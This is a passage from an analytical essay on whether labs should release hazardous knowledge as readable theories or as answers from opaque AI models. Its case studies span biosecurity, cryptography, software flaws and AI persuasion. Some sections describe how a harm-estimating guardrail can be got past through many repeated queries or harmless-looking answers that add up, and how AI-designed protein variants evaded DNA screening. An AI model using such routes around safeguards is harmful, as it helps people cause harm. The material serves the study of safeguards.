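The second case concerned H5N1 bird flu, which by 2018 had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections but did not spread reliably from person to person. In 2011 two groups of virologists reported laboratory work suggesting that it could do so. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing their papers. Opponents of publication feared that the details would make a dangerous strain much easier to create. Supporters replied that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds.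 In 2012 the board reversed its advice, and journals published both papers. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on both sides largely unresolved.

In 2013 researchers reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. At their request, the journal published the work without the genetic sequence, which also kept the sequence from most of the people who could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence had protected people from a much smaller hazard than the researchers believed, and had made the mistake harder to discover.

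Reviewers recognised a possible hazard in all three cases. That doesn't show that they usually do, because Lewis and colleagues chose some of the best-known controversies, and a hazard that everyone overlooked would not have caused a controversy. The papers also reported particular experimental results, whose dangers were fairly easy to see. A general theory is harder to review, because its dangers may be several steps removed from anything it states.

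The cases show more about what happens after someone raises a concern. People who agreed on what the mousepox paper said still disagreed about whether to publish it, and the H5N1 board changed its mind within months. Only the toxin's discoverers ended up publishing without the worrying part, and theirs was the hazard that turned out to be exaggerated. A laboratory can't assume that reviewers will reach a clear decision about a hazard just because they can recognize it.

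### False alarms

Reviewers can also see hazards that aren't there. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) tested whether people overestimate how badly others will react to research. They showed 983 American adults six controversial findings in behavioural science, one of them invented. A third chose which responses they would support, such as funding help for the people concerned or taking child sexual abuse less seriously. The others estimated how many people would support each response, and they overestimated support for the harmful responses to all six findings, and underestimated support for the helpful ones.

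Participants might have guessed carelessly or been dishonest about their own views, so Clark and colleagues ran a second study that tested three of the findings on 882 people. This time the people giving their own views believed their votes would send money to real initiatives, and the five most accurate guessers each won $100. The guessers still overestimated harmful responses to all three findings. In both studies, people who overestimated more were somewhat more likely to favour censoring dangerous science.

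The participants were not expert reviewers, and they estimated how ordinary people would respond, on average, to findings about society. A reviewer of a chemistry theory has to estimate what a few unusual people might do. Someone who overestimates the average person's response could still underestimate what those few would do. Clark says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings* that the next step is to find out how far the results apply to journal editors and reviewers.

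Even an unbiased reviewer would raise many false alarms if dangerous theories are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 theories are hazardous, and a reviewer flags 95% of those and 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer will flag 9 or 10 hazardous theories and 99 safe ones, so roughly nine in ten flagged theories are harmless. If the laboratory withholds everything flagged, nobody can use those 99 theories. By contrast, when a guardrail wrongly refuses an answer, one user goes without one answer and can complain or rephrase the question. Wrongly releasing a theory also has wider effects than wrongly giving an answer, because every reader gets all of the theory's consequences at once.

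### Holding back part of a theory

A laboratory that finds a hazard in a theory can withhold that part and publish the rest. For example, it could print the lake theory without the entry for algal blooms and remove eight numbers. The wardens would lose part of their restoration plan but could still use the rest.

However, readers may be able to restore the missing entry. They would notice the gap at once, because other entries mention blooms. They could fill it from public records if similar lakes behave alike and no hidden factor affects both blooms and their causes. With 100 yearly records for each of the eight combinations of causes, they could estimate each probability to within about five percentage points. Eighty lakes monitored for ten years would supply 800 records, which would be enough if the combinations were equally common. The entry would be much harder to restore if it depended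 on something nobody outside the laboratory had measured.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous to publish, because they save a malicious person the most work. By this reasoning, the laboratory should remove the entries that outsiders would find hardest to work out, even if other entries look more alarming. Removing eight dangerous-sounding numbers about algal blooms does little good if anyone with access to lake records can replace them. The hardest piece may also be a technique with many uses, which the laboratory would be especially reluctant to withhold. Lewis and colleagues also advise reviewers to forecast how a hazard will change. An entry that is safe to print today may still be one to remove if a harmful project needs a technique that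 is about to become much cheaper.

### Judging an answer by its effects

A reviewer who can't see the grounds for an answer can still ask what would happen if somebody received it. The guardrail in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues works this way. Written out, its comparison of the odds of a designated harm H with and without the answer is

rise = logit Q(H | do(release)) − logit Q(H | do(withhold))

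Q is the Predictor's estimate, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. The system treats a fall as zero and withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a threshold set in advance.

Suppose H is that somebody kills all the fish in the lake this year, and α is 0.5. A user asks when the fish are most vulnerable. The Predictor estimates a 1% chance of H without the answer and 1.5% with it. The log-odds of H rise by 0.41, which is below α, so the user gets the answer. If the estimate with the answer had been 2%, the rise would have been 0.70 and the system would have refused. Nobody needs to know how the Predictor worked out when the fish are most vulnerable to make this decision.

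Checking an answer also takes much less searching than checking a theory. The user has already chosen the question and the model has already done the inference, so the guardrail only has to evaluate that one answer. A laboratory could apply the same rule to a theory by estimating how much publication would raise the odds of H, but the Predictor would then have to account for everything readers might work out from the theory over many years.

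The rule's weakness is that both estimates come from the Predictor. If the true risk with the answer is 2%, but the Predictor estimates 1.5% because it misses one way of killing fish, the system releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α low enough to allow for errors in the estimates. They also intend the Predictor to count doubt about what "harm" covers as a reason for caution. But they write that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". People also have to choose H, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a very difficult decision that they do not resolve. If H is the death of the fish, the guardrail would not stop an answer that helped someone poison the town's drinking water.

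Their formal safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, and it would offer little reassurance about misuse even if it didn't. It concerns harms that require many wrong approvals in a coordinated pattern. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration. But a person who wants one dangerous design needs only one wrong approval. If the guardrail missed 1% of harmful questions, someone who asked 200 of them would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. The owner could prevent much of this by closing the account after the first few refusals.

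Risk can also accumulate across answers that pass separately. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.41 would take the risk from 1% to 38% if their effects were additive. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is a budget that limits the total rise. With a budget of 0.5, ten answers could each raise the log-odds by 0.05, taking the risk from 1% to about 1.6%. The guardrail can include a user's earlier questions in its estimate, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details of such budgets to future work.

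The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, but the botulinum case suggests that it isn't always. Wardens whose fish are dying might suffer more from a refusal than from a risky answer. Bengio and colleagues say that such situations need a separate analysis.

Reviewers could also ask for the Explainer's statements, which would show some of the grounds for an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that merely sounded plausible would give inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. But they concede that the network might contain knowledge that no explanation could put into words. An answer with an explanation is therefore easier to review than one without, but harder to review than a short theory.

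### Proteins the screening software missed

Companies that make DNA to order already review opaque outputs. A customer sends a sequence, which may encode a protein, and software checks it before the company makes anything. The sequence is a long string of letters with no description of what the protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) explains that the software usually finds the closest match in a database and flags the order if that match is a known hazard. This method checks what a sequence resembles, which is only a rough guide to what it does.

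Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well screening works against AI protein design. They used freely available software to produce variants of known dangerous proteins, with different sequences that might still do the same thing. According to Heise, a German technology news site, they submitted more than 75,000 variants to four commercial screening systems, which could not detect them reliably.

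Wittmann and colleagues then worked with the developers to repair the software. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the repaired systems caught 97% of the most dangerous variants. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so it isn't clear how many would have worked. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) describes a later, harder test in which two of the four repaired systems performed well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades.

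The first test supports the view that opaque outputs are hard to review, since software made to catch dangerous designs failed to flag thousands of them. But the repair shows that reviewers can do much better without learning how the design software arrived at its sequences. They needed examples of what they had missed and time to adjust. Dangerous proteins that resemble nothing on record remain a difficulty. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant challenge for the future.

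With a theory of what makes a protein harmful, software could check what a sequence does rather than what it looks like. The same theory might help someone design a harmful protein, so a laboratory might give it only to screening companies.

Screening at the point of manufacture also reduces the difference between the two releases, because the software checks a sequence the same way whether the customer worked it out from a published theory or got it from a model. Screening helps only where a harmful project depends on something a company can refuse to supply, so it doesn't protect against a harmful use that requires only a computer.

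### Reviewers and attackers read the same pages

The obvious objection to relying on readability is that it also helps people who intend harm. If a reviewer can trace the death of the fish back through low oxygen and algal blooms to fertiliser, so can someone who wants to kill the fish. A laboratory could make its theory harder to follow by using technical language and not mentioning possible misuse. Lewis and colleagues list this as an option, but warn that the protection may not last as scientific literature becomes easier to understand. Obscurity would also make the theory harder for honest readers to check.

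Reviewers read the theory before it is released. If they find that too much fertiliser in one week would kill the fish, the laboratory can delay publication until the wardens have locked the relevant drain. It can also give the theory only to people whose identity it has checked, as Lewis and colleagues suggest for hazardous information in general. Neither is possible if malicious readers get the theory at the same time as the reviewers.

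Reviewers have often become involved late. One of the H5N1 virologists had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the US board gave its advice. Lewis and colleagues argue that trying to impose secrecy so late can backfire, because a public argument about whether to release something draws attention to it and shows malicious people which methods experts fear. Voicing fears openly can backfire even when nobody is trying to keep a secret. Lewis and colleagues say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme. They recommend trying to predict hazards before the work begins.

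A laboratory whose AI writes the theories is in a better position than the H5N1 board was. It can review a theory before any outsider has seen it or heard about it at a conference, and it can search for hazards with more computing power than most attackers have. But this lead won't last indefinitely, because computing keeps getting cheaper after publication. Once malicious readers can afford to repeat the reviewers' whole search, they may search further and find hazards the reviewers didn't reach.

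How much reviewers gain by reading a theory first also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues point out that a few highly capable groups probably already know the easily discovered hazards, or will soon find them, so publishing those hazards does little harm and may help defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous but less skilled, many of them may be unable to make even easy discoveries. Reviewers then have a large advantage, because they can find dangers in a theory that those attackers would miss. But reviewers also have to write down what they find, and a laboratory would need to guard that document more carefully than the theory, because it lists hazards that readers of the theory would have to derive themselves.

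## Mathematics, software security and persuasion

A laboratory that finds a hazard in a theory must decide whether to publish the theory, and the decision depends partly on how honest readers would use it. In mathematics, software and persuasion, someone who wants to do harm often needs only a computer, so the difficulty of acquiring laboratory skills and scarce materials gives no protection. The most important consideration is whether a release helps people who would cause harm more than it helps those who would prevent it.

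### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers only if they would not have found the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another, and only if they can understand and apply it. The same conditions apply to defenders, who also need a working fix and a way to get it to everyone at risk. The owner of a website can repair it in one place, but millions of people with faulty locks would each have to change their own.

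The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Its limits depend on what the publisher releases. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who could almost have reached it themselves. Working code helps people with much less skill, and the weights of a trained network help people who can't afford to train one.

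Theories and answers therefore help different people. Suppose everyone has a skill score from 0 to 100, and a harmful method takes a score of 90 to discover, 60 to derive from a published theory and 20 to use once a model has spelled it out. The theory helps attackers who score between 60 and 90. The model's answers help anyone between 20 and 90 whose questions get past the guardrail, and there are probably far more people in the lower part of that range. But the score needed to use the theory may fall well below 60 if attackers have a capable language model to derive the method for them.

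Among defenders, the engineers who maintain a popular program probably have skill scores well over 60, so they can use a theory to work out which parts of the program are at risk and fix them all. An answer about one weakness lets them fix only that weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. If two laboratories publish the same theory in the same week, each release adds almost no harm by itself, but together the releases give attackers the theory. A laboratory that can't influence its rivals can reasonably count only the harm its own release adds. When only a few laboratories have a theory and can talk to one another, they should count the combined harm of their releases.

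### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Like an explicit causal theory, a theorem is written down and covers many cases, and people can apply it without the model that found it. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of claimed theorems but withheld the model that had produced them.

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased, unnamed model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They fall into 372 families, each containing a main result and related ones such as alternative proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top-tier service. The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which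 concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question about prime numbers. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts it used.

Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026),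 citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error.

Mathematicians have had trouble keeping up. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Most of the people who would have to judge a written result may therefore be unable to understand it, even when it is available to everyone.

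The reported checks covered only whether the results were correct and well presented. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked for documentation, references and, wherever possible, formal proofs. The group did not endorse the results, and it called on laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Neither Exame nor International Business Times mentions anyone checking the manuscripts for harmful uses.

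Proof-checking cannot determine whether a result is safe to release, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A correct method for breaking the encryption that protects bank transfers would pass the check, and would then be more dangerous because attackers would know it worked.

Someone looking for hazards can start by assuming that a result is true and asking what people could do with it, which takes far less reading than checking the proof. OpenAI published a guide of about 40 pages to the whole collection. A cryptographer would probably need only a day or two with it to pick out the manuscripts that bear on codes or fast algorithms. Those proofs would need a closer look. Some of the others might too, since the proof of a harmless theorem can contain a method with other uses.

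### Three more results

On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results and released each in a different way. It immediately released its model's output on a conjecture about waves, which also settles an old question about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Three outside experts spent ten days making the second proof, in computer science, easier to read before OpenAI released it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

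OpenAI has not released the third result, a 1,147-page proof that the equations of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, have a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first. So OpenAI held back this written result because it might be wrong, not because it might be dangerous.

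The physicists have reason to be careful. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, but the computer had not checked the argument that readers of the paper saw. Similarly, if a laboratory published a causal theory as a program with a readable text alongside it, reviewers might approve the text while a hazard remained in the program.

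The computer science result has the most obvious bearing on security. It disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the switch puzzles that can make even a short causal theory hard to use. The hypothesis says that the worst-case time needed to solve such a puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's method takes less time than that for large enough puzzles, but it is still slow. Geekweek notes that better methods might one day threaten encryption, but says the practical effect is very limited for now because the hardware requirements are enormous. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports OpenAI's statement that practical improvements "will require significant further research".

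A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its own model had found an almost identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. If the result had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have contained it alone, because both companies would have had to agree to keep it secret. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to think about the whole field makes most sense in such cases.

A hazard review would also conflict with what mathematicians want, because it requires somebody to read a result before everyone else does. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the advisory group recommended that companies not give chosen people early access to results, because this creates unequal access and lets a company benefit from its experts' reputations. Those objections are strong when the only issue is who gets to study a theorem first, but a hazard review has another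 purpose.

In general, open access to the model would be more hazardous than the published theorems in mathematics. Most theorems have no foreseeable harmful use, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Outsiders who could query the model would choose their own questions. A model that can settle a research question with three hours of computing could presumably also work on attacks, unless its owner refused such requests. The main exception is a theorem that provides a practical way to break a code.

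### Breaking one key or every key

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a result close to that exception. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm, for example, that a software update came from its maker. HAWK relies on a lattice, a repeating grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Each user keeps one description of the grid secret and publishes another, and an attacker has to work out the secret one from the public one. Mythos found a previously unnoticed symmetry that reduces this to a problem with roughly half as many dimensions.

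The designers of HAWK provided a small version, HAWK-256, as a test target. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the attack cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A large server can now break it in under four hours. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the estimate falls from 2^150 elementary operations to 2^108. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years instead of 45 billion billion, so HAWK-512 remains safe in practice.

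A single broken key is like an answer from an opaque model. Anyone who has it can forge one user's signature until that user replaces the key. A general method for breaking keys is like a theory, because it works on every key of the same size. New keys of that size would be just as vulnerable, so users have to move to longer keys or another scheme. But defenders who saw only one broken key would not know whether users had to switch, because they could not tell whether the attacker had a general method or had stolen that key.

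Anthropic published the method in full, but the code it released works only on HAWK-256. This restriction stops people who can run a program but can't write one. An expert could write the missing code from the papers but could not finish the calculation.

Publication was the right choice because HAWK was not yet in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, so its designers could still change it or NIST could reject it. If HAWK had already protected millions of devices, and the attack had been practical, the same papers would have given attackers a method long before anyone could update them all.

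Reviewers would have had trouble foreseeing this attack. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already published a proof that an extra symmetry of the right kind would make HAWK much easier to break. They said the result did not affect HAWK at the time, and they were right, because nobody knew of such a symmetry. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000, although human experts had examined HAWK for more than two years. The researcher supervising Mythos was not a specialist in lattices. A reviewer could correctly judge a paper harmless, and a model could soon make it dangerous by supplying the missing piece.

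### A review before publication

In November 2026, experts reviewed a written attack before its release. Anthropic had obtained new results about lattice codes earlier that month, and Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that 21 leading cryptographers worked with the company to "review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances". On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers describing a quantum-computer attack on module lattices, which underlie two new encryption and signature standards.

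The attack poses no practical danger. It would need a quantum computer far beyond any existing one, and it would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* adds that at the key sizes people use, it would be much slower than the best existing attacks. Because the method was written down, experts could calculate how the number of operations grows with the size of the key.

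In the week before publication, rumours spread that AI companies were withholding results that could end internet security. Until the papers came out, nobody outside the review could show that the rumours were exaggerated. An opaque model's answer that lattice codes were weaker than people had thought would not have helped anyone show this. The case supports the view that readable theories are safer, but it was an easy one because the reviewers did not have to decide what to do about a working attack.

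Some written results would help defenders almost exclusively. Many lattice codes are related to the closest vector problem, which involves finding the grid point nearest to a given location. People can do this by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method for hundreds of dimensions. A proof that the problem is hard to solve even approximately would give defenders some reason for confidence without giving attackers a method to use. That confidence would be limited because such proofs usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, while a code may depend on easier ones.

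A laboratory can also prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. To show that it had broken a HAWK-256 key, it could ask a stranger to choose a message, which the laboratory would then sign with that key. For attacks that nobody can run yet, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could support an estimate of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break a code, while keeping the design of the calculation secret. Defenders would know that they had to replace the code but would learn little about how to design a better one. Attackers would learn that the attack is possible, which may be enough to make them look for it.

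Once a code is widely used, a practical method of breaking it is a greater hazard than any number of broken keys, because users may need years to replace the code. The laboratory should then warn the people who maintain the code and publish the method only after they have had time to act. If nobody uses the code yet, full publication is better.

### One flaw or a whole class

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to favour defenders. Makers can often write a fix within weeks, and many programs update automatically. Attackers can also find such flaws themselves more easily than they could make a scientific discovery, so secrecy protects less.

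A report of one software flaw is like an answer, and it loses most of its value to attackers when the maker fixes the flaw. An account of a class of flaws is like a theory because it explains a mistake that many programs share and helps the reader find new examples, so both attackers and defenders can use it for years.

Suppose 1,000 programs share a mistake. If researchers publish it, 900 makers fix their programs at the end of the first month and the other 100 never do. Attackers can then exploit 1,000 programs in the first month and 100 in each of the next eleven, a total of 2,100 program-months in a year. If the researchers stay silent, attackers can exploit all 1,000 programs all year, or 12,000 program-months, if they already know about the mistake, and none if they don't. By this measure, publishing is better if there is more than a 17.5% chance (2,100/12,000) that attackers already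 know. If the researchers privately warn the makers a month before publishing, the threshold falls to 10%.

These figures depend on most makers being able to fix the mistake. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a method by which someone with an ordinary key to an office or hotel could work out the master key that opens every door. Blaze wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and the calculation partly supports them. If none of the 1,000 makers can fix the mistake, publication is certain to leave 12,000 program-months of exposure, while silence leaves that many only if attackers already know. But the locksmiths' customers needed to know about the flaw to decide whether to keep using master keys.

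Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, falls somewhere between the two. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but these can leave traces from which an attacker may infer secret data. Manufacturers could not simply remove the guessing, because it makes processors fast, and for years researchers kept finding new variants that earlier patches did not necessarily stop. Chip designers and browser makers needed the general explanation to protect their products, even though attackers could read it too.

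### Restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers, to use the model for defence (Miller 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview*). OpenAI likewise restricted the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

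Anthropic thus withheld the model from the public in April and published one of its general methods of attack in July. This suggests the company considered it more dangerous to let people choose the model's targets than to publish particular results. It is weak evidence about theories in general, because the methods Anthropic published threatened no system in use. Neither company had a complete theory of software flaws to release, so neither had to choose between publishing one and granting access to a model. Mythos also does more than answer questions, because it can exploit the flaws it finds.

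Even so, the restriction makes sense in terms of the Goldilocks zone. An account of a class of flaws is useful to people who can find examples in a program and work out how to exploit them, but a model that does both is useful even to people with hardly any skill. The model may also find flaws faster than developers can fix them. If it finds 500 serious flaws a month in widely used programs and developers can fix 200, the backlog grows by 300 a month, and anyone else with a similar model can find the same flaws.

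In software, open access to such a model is therefore more hazardous than publishing a theory of a class of flaws, if makers can fix those flaws. The theory is more hazardous when the flaws cannot be fixed or take very long to fix, and when the model's owner gives access only to defenders.

### Whether a theory of persuasion persuades

Persuasion is harder to defend against than software attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate the head of a company on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can remove it with a software update.

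*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

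One of these experiments came close to testing how much a written theory of persuasion would help someone persuade others. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could read the AI's instructions, practise against it, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. This is more help than most published theories would give a reader. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have made no difference.

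The same experiment included an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
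| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came mostly from the amount of information the AI could deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect.

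The theory could therefore be shortened to "make as many factual claims as possible." The debaters could understand this but couldn't type fast enough to do it. With coaching, they went from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half. Judging from the gap between the two versions of the AI, doubling the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. At that rate, the debaters' extra claims should have added about 1.6 points, which is within the observed range. The rule is rough, since the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive.

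A written theory may help persuaders more than the coaching results suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations. In a real campaign, people could paste in prepared paragraphs, and a book of effective arguments might help them more than the tool did.

A written theory is also more useful to someone who has a model to apply it. Earlier research found that giving people information was the most effective way to change their attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues included that strategy in the instructions for every AI in the three opinion experiments. They did not test the models without it, so it isn't clear how much it added. But a propagandist with a downloaded model could use the published finding in the same way, and no owner could refuse the request.

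Hackenburg and colleagues published their explanation of the AI's advantage but withheld all but 24 of the transcripts. They did so partly because the transcripts often contain personal data, and partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train persuasion models. Here the data seem more hazardous than the theory, because a model trained on thousands of examples can learn much that the theory leaves out.

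The published explanation also helps defenders. If the advantage depends on long, fast messages, a platform could remove much of it by limiting automated accounts to human speed and length. Nobody could have worked this out from a single persuasive message. But such a limit would not stop one AI from talking to thousands of people at once, and it would inconvenience people who want long answers. Fact-checking would also help, because participants' impressions that a partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

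The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the humans' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations work, but someone who wanted to change opinions permanently would probably have to keep talking to people. That requires a running system, and if someone else owns it, they can notice the campaign and stop it.

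Scale matters more than the skill a theory could add. A hundred canvassers who each hold 20 conversations a day reach 2,000 people. If a theory made each conversation 2.5 points more effective, the top of the plausible range for coaching, the total gain would be 5,000 points a day. An AI that held 100,000 conversations a day at 12.9 points each would produce 1.29 million points. Few people would agree to a long political conversation unless somebody paid them, as in these experiments, but the AI would still have a large advantage with far fewer conversations.

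The interactive system is therefore the greater hazard in persuasion. A published theory adds little to what a person working alone can do. It becomes a serious hazard mainly when someone can give it to a capable model that has no owner who could refuse the request.

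## Nuclear physics, chemistry and biology

A propagandist with a downloaded model needs little else, but someone who wants a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The effect of releasing knowledge therefore depends on how many people can meet the other requirements. Suppose 1,000 people want a certain weapon, and a release raises the share who know how to make it from 10% to 90%. If one in 10,000 of them can get the material, the release adds an average of 0.08 people who have both the knowledge and the material; if one in ten can get it, the release adds 80. The same text can therefore be almost harmless in one field and disastrous in another, and it can become more dangerous when a material gets cheaper.

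### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, when news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to help keep further work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Spencer Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* (1976), both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would work and taking precautions.

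By mid-March, groups in New York and Paris had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers, and Szilard's friends telegraphed a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who was first, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support the plan, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

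Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared losing credit for its discoveries and then funding for nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb. The group also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken American news report made the main result seem already public. On 22 April the group published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. The same may have happened in the Soviet Union.

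The next year Szilard succeeded in keeping narrower results secret. Fermi and a colleague had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and found the absorption weak enough that a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but Columbia's George Pegram persuaded him to do so. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

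The German scientists had the general theory of fission, which had been in print since 1939, but they went wrong because they lacked one correct measurement. A one-word answer from a trusted source, confirming that carbon would work, could have helped them more than another general theory. But without an explanation, they might not have believed an answer that contradicted their own experiment. A paper explaining how Fermi had made the measurement could have shown them their mistake. An explanation that people can follow makes a true result more convincing to everyone, including those who would misuse it.

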